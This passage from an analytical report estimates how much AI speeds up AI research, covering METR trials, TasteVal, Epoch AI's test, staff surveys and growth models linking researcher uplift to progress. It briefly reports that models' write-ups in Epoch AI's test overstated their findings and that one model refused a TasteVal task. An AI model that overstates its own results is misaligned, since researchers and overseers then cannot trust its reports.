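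A speedup in time can also look larger than the difference in results behind it. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 make 90% of their total improvement in the first 4.4 hours and spend the rest of the day on the last 10%. People with Fable 5 then need to be only about 11% ahead at that point for a speedup of 1.8. If improvement continued steadily all day, the same speedup would require a lead of about 80%. Forecasters should therefore ask for the whole curve of performance over time as well as the ratio.

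The clock counts active human time, so a model that works alone for long periods between instructions could do very well without the project ending any sooner. That is reasonable for measuring researcher uplift, but a company waiting for the result would care about both active human time and calendar time.

Finally, a computer can score the task in minutes, and AI models are strongest on tasks of that kind. METR published the work as a research note on a pilot. The factor of 1.8 is best read as the gain from a better model on one kind of engineering, and it is unlikely to be the same for deciding which research project to start.

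### When AI does the research itself

Other tests compare AI working alone with people working alone. They show which parts of a researcher's job AI could take over, but they don't measure how much AI speeds up researchers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well people and models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. On each task, a "Researcher" describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the "Coder", writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, whether the Researcher was a person or a model. Each Researcher had one NVIDIA H100 chip, with limits of 40 hours of computing and 120 hours of elapsed time. This design holds other factors fixed, so a model can't win by writing better code or using more chips.

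The human baseline came from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They could spend 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but its interval (0.76 to 3.81) includes 1, so it may not have been better than the best expert.

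The rate of improvement on TasteVal depends heavily on the measure. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of the computing used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Flattening curves like the one in the METR example could produce this gap, because where a curve is nearly flat, a slightly better result corresponds to a large saving in computing. Quoting only the three-month figure would therefore be misleading about how much the models' research has improved.

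For attribution, the multiplier is more like extra chips than extra staff. A laboratory that lets Opus 5.5 choose its experiments might get results that would otherwise take 2.3 times as much experiment compute. The growth accounting described earlier would record this gain in the residual, since the numbers of chips and researchers haven't changed. But frontier laboratories run experiments on far more than one chip, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. Because they chose the problems, the models never had to decide what was worth studying.

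Models do less well at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark with a confusingly similar name, used 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Other researchers would agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model could in principle be right and still be marked wrong. In November 2026, METR gave models the harder task of designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

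Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and the models tested had never seen the paper describing it. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, while Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and their write-ups overstated their findings.

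That is a poor result, but the comparison was unusually hard because Epoch AI picked a human method already known to work. Many research teams try ideas that fail, and those ideas don't become benchmarks. Giving a few human teams the same problem and budget would show how often people reach even 15%. The test will also be useful only for a short time, because each new model may have read about the method. Two newer models had, and they did better but still didn't match it completely.

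TasteVal and Epoch AI's test conflict less than they appear to, because they test different kinds of work. In TasteVal, a model improves its score on a defined problem step by step. In Epoch AI's test, the score is also defined, but the model has to find a new idea that produces a large gain. If AI speeds up the first kind of work several times over and barely helps with the second, a researcher's total speedup depends mostly on how much of their work is the first kind.

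### Asking the staff

Most of the direct evidence on uplift among researchers at the leading companies is self-reported. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the median self-reported uplift among a small group of heavy users was 2x. Kwa notes that the median was 4x by March 2026. These figures are hard to compare because the respondents changed as well as the models. METR (2026) points out that Anthropic's surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, while the one for Claude Mythos Preview polled 130 people on Slack. Heavy users probably gain more than average, so the true rise could be steeper than from 2x to 4x, but the later group could also have understood the question differently.

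In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised an earlier survey about Opus 4.6 that the report relied on, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the model posed very little risk of automating research, but for other reasons, and considered the survey weak evidence either way. The later poll of 130 people addresses the complaint about sample size, but not the more basic one that people are bad at estimating what they would have done without AI.

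In METR's own survey, which ran from February to April 2026, the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, how long the same tasks would take without AI (speed) and how much useful work they would deliver (value). The median answer was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on which of three value questions METR used. The earlier example of the ten charts suggests why such a gap is to be expected.

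For the value questions, respondents estimated how many months it would have taken to deliver last month's value without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire instead. The second number should be larger, since extra staff are worth less than extra speed, but it wasn't clearly larger. Respondents apparently didn't distinguish between the two questions, so even a perfectly worded survey question might get an answer to a vaguer one.

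Other details suggest that the true values are lower. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured speedup in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. The response rate to METR's emails was also only about 2%, and those who replied may well have been more interested in AI than the rest.

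METR recommends asking managers, who can compare the output of many people, and asking about value instead of speed. To make respondents think harder, it also suggests asking how much money they would want in return for giving up AI for a month, then actually taking the tools away from some of them. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but respondents do not currently have to act on their answers.

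### Whether Anthropic's 4x can be right

In an essay, Redwood Research tested Anthropic's figure by working out what would follow if it meant a fourfold serial acceleration, the strongest of the four readings given earlier. An AI that useful would be far closer to replacing programmers than most observers believed. The essay's author would have cut the expected wait for full automation of coding from about 4 years to 1.3, and for AI that matches human AI researchers from 5 years to 2.5. The author considered a fourfold acceleration very unlikely and guessed that the true factor was about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering work alone.

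Anthropic's own statements also fit badly with reading its 4x figure as everyone working four times faster. The company estimated that doubling its overall progress would require an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed, which would be 40x if the observed uplift was 4x. Redwood Research thinks about 5x would be enough. Either Anthropic believes faster researchers add remarkably little to progress, or its 4x measures something much weaker than a fourfold speedup of everyone's work. The second explanation seems more likely, given how people answered METR's questions.

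The figures above allow a rough correction to Anthropic's 4x. Developers in METR's first trial thought that AI had cut their time by about 20% when it had raised it by 19%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.19/0.80, or about 1.5. Dividing 4x by 1.5 gives a 2.7x gain in speed. In METR's survey, value was between 1.4/3 and 2/3 of speed, so the corresponding gain in value would be between 1.3x and 1.8x. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55x is in the middle of that range. The agreement offers only limited support for the estimate, since people may judge today's tools better than they judged those of early 2025, and some of the respondents may already have been thinking of value rather than speed.

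Kwa, a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, gets a higher figure without relying on self-reported productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff merged about eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an uplift of √8, or 2.8x. But AI also writes longer programs. In METR's first trial, developers with AI added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task, and a middle value of 1.83 would lower the uplift to about 2.1x. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5x.

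Kwa's figure is for a slightly later period, when Anthropic's staff had better models, which may explain part of the difference. The rest depends largely on how much of the extra code was worth writing. For Anthropic in the spring of 2026, a researcher uplift between 1.3x and 2.8x seems reasonable, with values near 2x more plausible than either end. Anthropic could narrow this range by having engineers judge the usefulness of a random sample of its code without knowing which parts AI wrote.

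### From one researcher to a whole laboratory

Even if a trial measured exactly how much AI speeds up individual researchers, their laboratory could gain much less. Suppose 100 researchers each prepare one experiment a week and share a cluster that can run 100 a week. A trial gives AI to one of them, who then prepares two, and the cluster runs the extra experiment with hardly any delay. The trial correctly measures an uplift of 2x. If all 100 then get AI, they prepare 200 experiments a week, but the cluster can still run only 100, so the laboratory gains only from being able to choose the better half to run.

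A trial inside a company can also underestimate how much AI speeds up research. If people with AI write tools that their colleagues use, the colleagues without AI get faster too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 combined staff surveys with performance data, computing records and about 15 interviews. None of these sources involves randomly assigning access to AI, so they can't separate this spillover from AI's direct effect.

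Randomising whole teams would address both problems. Each team would get a fixed share of the cluster for a few months and be randomly assigned either the newest models or older ones. Spillovers would then mostly stay within a team, and queues for chips would form as they do in the company. The trial would measure how much the newest models speed up a team's research at a given amount of compute, which is much closer to what a forecaster needs. It would still not measure the progress speedup, which also depends on how fast training runs grow.

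## From faster researchers to faster progress

Converting researcher uplift into a progress speedup takes two steps. If the uplift is $U$, labour has the exponent $\alpha$ in research effort and experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate, software improves

$$V = U^{\alpha}$$

times as fast as before. If software normally supplies a share $f$ of overall progress and larger training runs supply the rest, the progress speedup is

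$$P = fV + (1 - f)$$

A forecaster can use these equations in either direction. In July 2026 Kwa worked upward from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced, and in November Cotra worked downward from the pace at which Anthropic's models improved. Kwa thought a doubling would need an uplift of about 3.5, while Cotra thought it might need 10. Their estimates differed partly because they were considering doublings of different things.

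### From merged code to researcher uplift

Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in merged code reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic concedes there that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa combines code $q_c$ and all other work $q_o$ in a Cobb-Douglas formula,

$$Y = q_c^{\,c}\; q_o^{\,1-c}$$

where $Y$ is research output and $c$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets $c$ at one half, roughly the median of what people suggested when asked. Under this formula, researchers keep dividing their time in the same proportions however fast coding becomes. If AI helps with nothing but code, the amount of other work stays the same, and

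$$U = 8^{0.5} \times 1^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or 1.78. But the law assumes a fixed mix of tasks. Under that assumption, code output could not have risen eightfold, because even if coding took no time, researchers could only do twice as much of everything, including code.

How far researchers change their mix depends on the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ between code and other work. It is 0 if they need the two in fixed proportions, 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case, and higher if extra code can easily make up for less of the other work. If AI makes an hour of coding $h$ times as productive and $M$ is the increase in code output, Kwa's general formulas are

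$$U = \left[c\,h^{\sigma-1} + (1-c)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{h^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Setting $M$ to 8 and solving for the rest gives:

| $\sigma$ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with $\sigma$ because two effects nearly cancel. When $\sigma$ is low, researchers respond to faster coding by moving time to their other work, so an eightfold rise in code output requires an enormous coding speedup, which frees a lot of time. When $\sigma$ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour produces the same rise. Kwa also uses the table to rule out values of $\sigma$ well below 0.5, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more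 than 3.5% of their time on code.

The cancellation is a coincidence. Near $\sigma = 1$, each unit of $\sigma$ changes the logarithm of $U$ by about

$$c(1-c)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right]$$

which is zero when $M$ is $e^2$, or 7.39, and only 0.02 when $M$ is 8. If code output reached 20 times its old level, the uplift would be 3.4 with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and 6.0 with a $\sigma$ of 2, so the method will become less reliable as code output grows. Even now, the result depends heavily on the time share. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the uplift is 1.9, and if they spent 70%, it is 4.3.

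AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code more than on high-stakes code. Allowing for this, Kwa estimates an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. The range falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 if AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which is the middle value from METR's first trial. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025.

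Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check, and suggests that such code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Other code is useful but isn't research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer interface a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Such fixes help customers but do little to speed up development of the next model.

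Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems could reduce the real increase in code to about 2.5 times. The uplift would then be √2.5, or about 1.6, close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55. But Kwa's calculation includes only AI's help with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. An uplift of about 2 therefore still seems a fair estimate.

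### From uplift to overall progress

For the exponents, Kwa borrows a formula from Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by experiment compute to the power 0.45. An uplift of 2.83 then gives

$$V = 2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.77$$

and doubling the pace of software research requires an uplift of

$$2^{1/0.55} \approx 3.5$$

Kwa compares this 3.5 with Anthropic's threshold, but the threshold is about overall capabilities, so the calculation needs another step. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of progress to software. With $f$ at two thirds, an uplift of 2.83 raises the overall pace by

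$$P = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.77 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.5$$

Doubling overall progress requires software to improve (2 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

The exponent of 0.55 is Redwood Research's judgement, and its essay also calls 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Each row below keeps software's share at two thirds:

| Labour exponent | Software speedup from an uplift of 2.83 | Progress speedup from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift that doubles software progress | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
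|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The progress speedup in the third column varies by less than half, while the uplift in the last column varies almost sixfold. Estimating the progress speedup from a modest uplift is therefore much safer than estimating the uplift from a large progress speedup.

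Budget shares offer a rough check on the exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. An exponent of one third would increase the uplift needed for an overall doubling to 2.5³, or about 16. But that estimate includes the cost of final training runs, which aren't part of research, so labour's share of research costs should be higher.

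The same equations give the labour exponent implied by other forecasts. According to Redwood Research, an overall doubling requires an uplift of about 8 in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That gives an exponent of ln 2.5/ln 8, or 0.44. Anthropic's own estimate seems to imply an uplift of 40, which gives an exponent of 0.25. That exponent is below the lowest value Redwood Research considers plausible, and Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate.

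### Working back from doubled progress

Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as a year earlier, and asks how productive researchers must have become if AI caused the change. If training compute grows at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra progress. With $P$ at 2, the earlier equation becomes

$$V = 1 + \frac{1}{f}$$

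so software must improve 2.5 times as fast if it normally supplies two thirds of progress, and 3 times as fast if it supplies half. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. The lower end describes a smaller speedup or some help from other causes, since merely doubling software progress can't double overall progress while training compute grows as before.

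Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which makes $\alpha$ one half. The uplift is therefore the square of the software speedup, between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9.

That is the uplift needed when the acceleration starts. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. The ideas production function shows how much more. Suppose that growth in staff and compute was just enough to keep software improving at a steady logarithmic rate $g_0$ before AI helped. To hold the rate at $V g_0$ with the same growth in staff and compute, the uplift itself has to grow at the rate

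$$g_U = \frac{\beta\,(V-1)\,g_0}{\lambda\,\alpha}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work. Take software that used to improve threefold a year, so that $g_0$ is 1.10, with $V$ at 2.5, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.5 and no duplication. The uplift then has to grow by 1.65 in logarithms, or about fivefold, every year. Starting from 6.3, it must reach 9.4 after three months and 14 after six.

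Cotra estimates the current uplift at roughly 10x but stresses that much higher or lower values are plausible. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about 12x, which is consistent with this estimate, but staff have overestimated such gains before.

The gap between 3.5 and 10 comes from adding one assumption at a time:

| Assumptions | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Software progress doubles, with a labour exponent of 0.55 (Kwa) | 3.5 |
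| Overall progress doubles, and software normally supplies two thirds of it | 5.3 |
| The labour exponent is 0.5 instead | 6.3 |
| The doubling has also lasted for three months, on the illustrative figures above | 9.4 |
| The doubling has only just begun, but software normally supplies half of progress | 9.0 |

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for mid-2026 is therefore much further from a doubling of overall progress than it seems when compared with 3.5. Anthropic's staff had better models by October, but a rise in uplift from 2.5 to 10 within a few months would be extraordinary. If both the estimate and METR's finding are roughly right, something besides researchers' speed probably contributed to the doubling, or else the equation that links them is wrong.

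### Whether labour can replace experiment compute

The formula $V = U^{\alpha}$ assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute. (Kwa's elasticity is a different one, between code and a researcher's other work.) Researchers can save compute by choosing experiments more carefully or by learning more from small ones, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal. But if an idea eventually needs a large test, more thinking can't replace the compute that test requires.

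For other elasticities, with experiment compute on its old path, the software speedup is

$$V = \left[\alpha\,U^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, even infinitely fast researchers can't raise $V$ above $(1-\alpha)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. The table uses a labour exponent of 0.55 and a hypothetical 2.5-fold acceleration in software progress, which would double overall progress. The third column gives the share of that acceleration, measured in logarithms, that an uplift of 2.83 explains.

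| $\sigma$ | Software speedup from an uplift of 2.83 | AI's share of a 2.5-fold software acceleration | Highest possible software speedup | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 71% | No limit | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 62% | No limit | 5.3 |
| 0.61 | 1.6 | 53% | 3.5 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 48% | 2.2 | Impossible |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 33% | 1.4 | Impossible |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | Impossible |

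Cotra's calculation works only if the elasticity $\sigma$ is fairly close to 1 or above it. If $\sigma$ were 0.5, faster researchers alone could not have doubled Anthropic's progress, however fast they were. Anyone who accepts both the doubling and the low elasticity would have to conclude that something else, such as experiment compute, had also grown faster than before.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If a 1% fall in the relative price of compute led companies to use more than 1% more of it per employee, compute was replacing labour easily and $\sigma$ was above 1. They estimated it as the slope in

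$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where $E$ is experiment compute, $L$ is staff, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. On this estimate, labour replaces compute easily.

They also tried the alternative described under growth accounting, in which the useful input is the number of large experiments. The relevant price is then that of a large experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without large experiments. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean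 that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This makes the number of large experiments constant, so the estimate near zero depends entirely on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of R&D compute used for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would distort the result only if the true ratio changed over the years.

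There are other weaknesses:

- The headcounts include sales and operations staff.
- Many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources.
- Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used in some years.
- Companies may have bought compute for reasons unrelated to its price, such as expected revenue.

The estimate of 2.58 relies on somewhat better data. But adding training compute to its equation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the equation were correct.

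Later work has not produced a better measurement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive. It recommends measuring directly how much research effort increases when AI capabilities improve, which would not require knowing the whole formula. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes these values from other models of automation. These values describe how well AI researchers running on chips can replace human ones, and Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so the 0.61 is not evidence about this bottleneck.

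Most of the AI researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, by the research organisation Forethought, named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so abundant labour wouldn't bring enormous speedups. These answers are useful evidence about current laboratories, which have organised themselves around plentiful chips and scarce researchers. Laboratories would probably choose different projects if researchers became plentiful. An elasticity of substitution between labour and compute somewhat below 1 seems most likely for a change that happens within a few months, and a higher one over several years.

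### When experiment compute grows with the uplift

Cotra assumes that experiment compute didn't grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand that compute in proportion to the uplift, because faster researchers can use more experiments.

If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as fast and experiment compute is also 2.5 times what it would otherwise have been, research effort rises 2.5-fold under constant returns, whatever the elasticity. Software progress then becomes 2.5 times as fast, and overall progress doubles. The uplift needed at the start falls from 5.3 to 2.5, which is Kwa's central estimate for mid-2026. Extra compute could therefore account for much of the difference between Kwa's and Cotra's calculations.

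It would also reduce AI's share. With Redwood Research's exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the logarithmic gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. This is consistent with multiplying 80% by 0.55, which gives 44%.

The split is this clear only when $\sigma$ is 1. With lower elasticities, the two increases have a joint effect, and AI's share depends on the order of counting:

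| $\sigma$ | AI's share, counted before compute | AI's share, counted after compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 76% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

A low elasticity therefore may not mean that AI contributed little. If the laboratory bought chips to match its faster researchers, the chips and the researchers would each have achieved little without the other. Tadepalli's argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so the obvious test is to compare the company's actual experiment compute with its earlier trend. Even then, someone who counts chips bought because of AI's success as part of AI's full effect would credit AI with more than 44%.

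### Forethought's speed-up calculator

The calculations so far describe the pace at a given moment. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* (Forethought) estimates a lasting speedup after AI has taken over all AI research. It assumes that the feedback from better AI to better software is too weak to keep accelerating progress.

The calculator combines two effects. Automated researchers multiply and improve as computing grows, so research labour grows faster than it did through hiring. Better software also makes AI researchers more productive, and they improve the software further. If $r$ is the strength of this feedback, it multiplies the pace of software progress by

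$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is below 1. Davidson's quick best guesses made software progress 3.3 times as fast. With software supplying half of overall progress, the total speedup is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3, or about 2.1.

That result is very sensitive to $r$, especially when $r$ is close to 1. With constant exponents, $r$ equals the labour exponent multiplied by the returns to research, $\lambda/\beta$. Tadepalli lists published estimates of these returns for several fields. The table combines three of them with a labour exponent of 0.55, and supposes that faster growth in researchers would by itself raise software progress 1.4-fold:

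| Field behind the estimate | Returns to research | $r$ | Software speedup | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.46 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.69 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.04 | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

The estimate for language models is the most relevant, but its interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. At the lower end, $r$ would be 0.59, and software would improve 3.4 times as fast instead of accelerating without limit. The calculator also assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant rate after automation. If that growth slowed, software progress and training runs would slow too.

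*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different method to estimate the strength of today's feedback. By its calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9%, so the feedback has roughly 0.6 of the strength it needs. Feedback that stayed at 0.6 would multiply the steady pace of software progress by 2.5, and a rise to 0.8 would multiply it by 5. But the 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own uplift. If they overstate it, the feedback is weaker than 0.6, and the forecast magnifies the error.

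## Attribution inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Better records could replace many of the guesses in these calculations. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed some of their records. OpenAI published figures about its researchers, and Anthropic let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks but then limited what METR could publish.

### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

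OpenAI published two reports titled *Research acceleration* in 2026. The first, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", appeared on 6 September. In it, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The sequel, subtitled "The jagged frontier", appeared on 18 November.

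By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, cites a figure of up to $23,000 a day from the November report.

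Agent hours measure how long programs ran, which is an input to research, and the value of each hour is unknown. If an agent-hour were worth as much as a researcher's hour, agents would have raised OpenAI's total research labour to 4.1 times the human part. At a tenth of that value, the figure would be 1.31 times. Agent hours can also move in the opposite direction to productivity, because chips that let an agent finish the same job in half the time would halve its hours, while an agent that fails and starts again adds to them.

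Spending weights the agents' work by price, which is an improvement, but it isn't clear which price to use. The two percentiles imply an average of at least $940 a day per researcher, since the top tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 each and the next four tenths at least $600 each. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, agents make up about 32% of the combined cost of people and agents. If running the models costs OpenAI a tenth of what customers pay, as dprkay supposes, the share is about 4%. By Benjamin Jones's rule about spending shares, doubling agents' productivity per dollar would raise the joint output of people and agents by at most 25% in the first case and 3% in the second.

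dprkay also reads from OpenAI's chart that spending at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August. Nobody claims that research output doubled in those five weeks.

### Experiments, task success and OpenAI's capability index

Experiments are closer to research output. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly over the same period.

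That caveat rules out crediting the rise to AI alone, as a simple identity shows:

$$\frac{\text{experiments}}{\text{experimenter}} = \frac{\text{experiment compute per experimenter}}{\text{compute per experiment}}$$

Suppose each experimenter used to run 8 experiments a month and now runs 20, while compute per experimenter has doubled. The average experiment must then use 20% less compute. AI may have helped researchers design smaller tests, or they may have moved on to questions that need smaller ones.

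The doubling of compute doesn't settle what caused the rest either. The new chips explain most of the increase if experiments used to wait in a queue for chips, but the agents explain most of it if chips used to sit idle because nobody had time to write the code. A laboratory can tell these cases apart from its queue data, but OpenAI published none. Agents also make it easier for people who never ran experiments to run one or two, which could enlarge the denominator and pull the average down.

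Demand for technical support at OpenAI is a less prominent measure, but it separates AI's contribution from that of compute better. New posts per day in one of the company's main internal support channels fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. More chips and more experiments would normally produce more requests for help, so researchers were probably taking their questions to agents instead. This shows only that AI relieved one bottleneck, and OpenAI didn't estimate how much time it saved.

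OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents' sessions succeeded, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If researchers delegate harder work as the agents improve, the success rate can stay flat while AI's contribution grows.

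The November figures were uneven. According to Udinmwen, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Suppose that all these tasks take a person three hours, that instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and that a failed attempt is worthless:

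| Task | Success rate | Hours saved per attempt | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a training run | 79% | 1.87 | 62% |
| Typical task of two to four hours | 46% | 0.88 | 29% |
| Complex inference coding | 25% | 0.25 | 8% |

A researcher who did equal amounts of all three would work 1.5 times as fast, far below the speedup one might expect from a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays. If checking took 45 minutes instead of 30, delegating the inference coding would save nothing.

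OpenAI sorts its November measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include agent usage and the cost of that usage relative to human labour. The outputs include lines of code changed, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only the index measures the models that the research produces. Code and experiments are intermediate steps, and a laboratory can double both without improving its next model.

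Larger training runs raise the index even if researchers work no faster. Epoch AI's public index showed no break in trend in 2026, although OpenAI's use of agents grew greatly. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity, and it gives no figure for AI's share.

### A week with less compute for Astra

The September report also contains an accidental experiment. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in this kind of work, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

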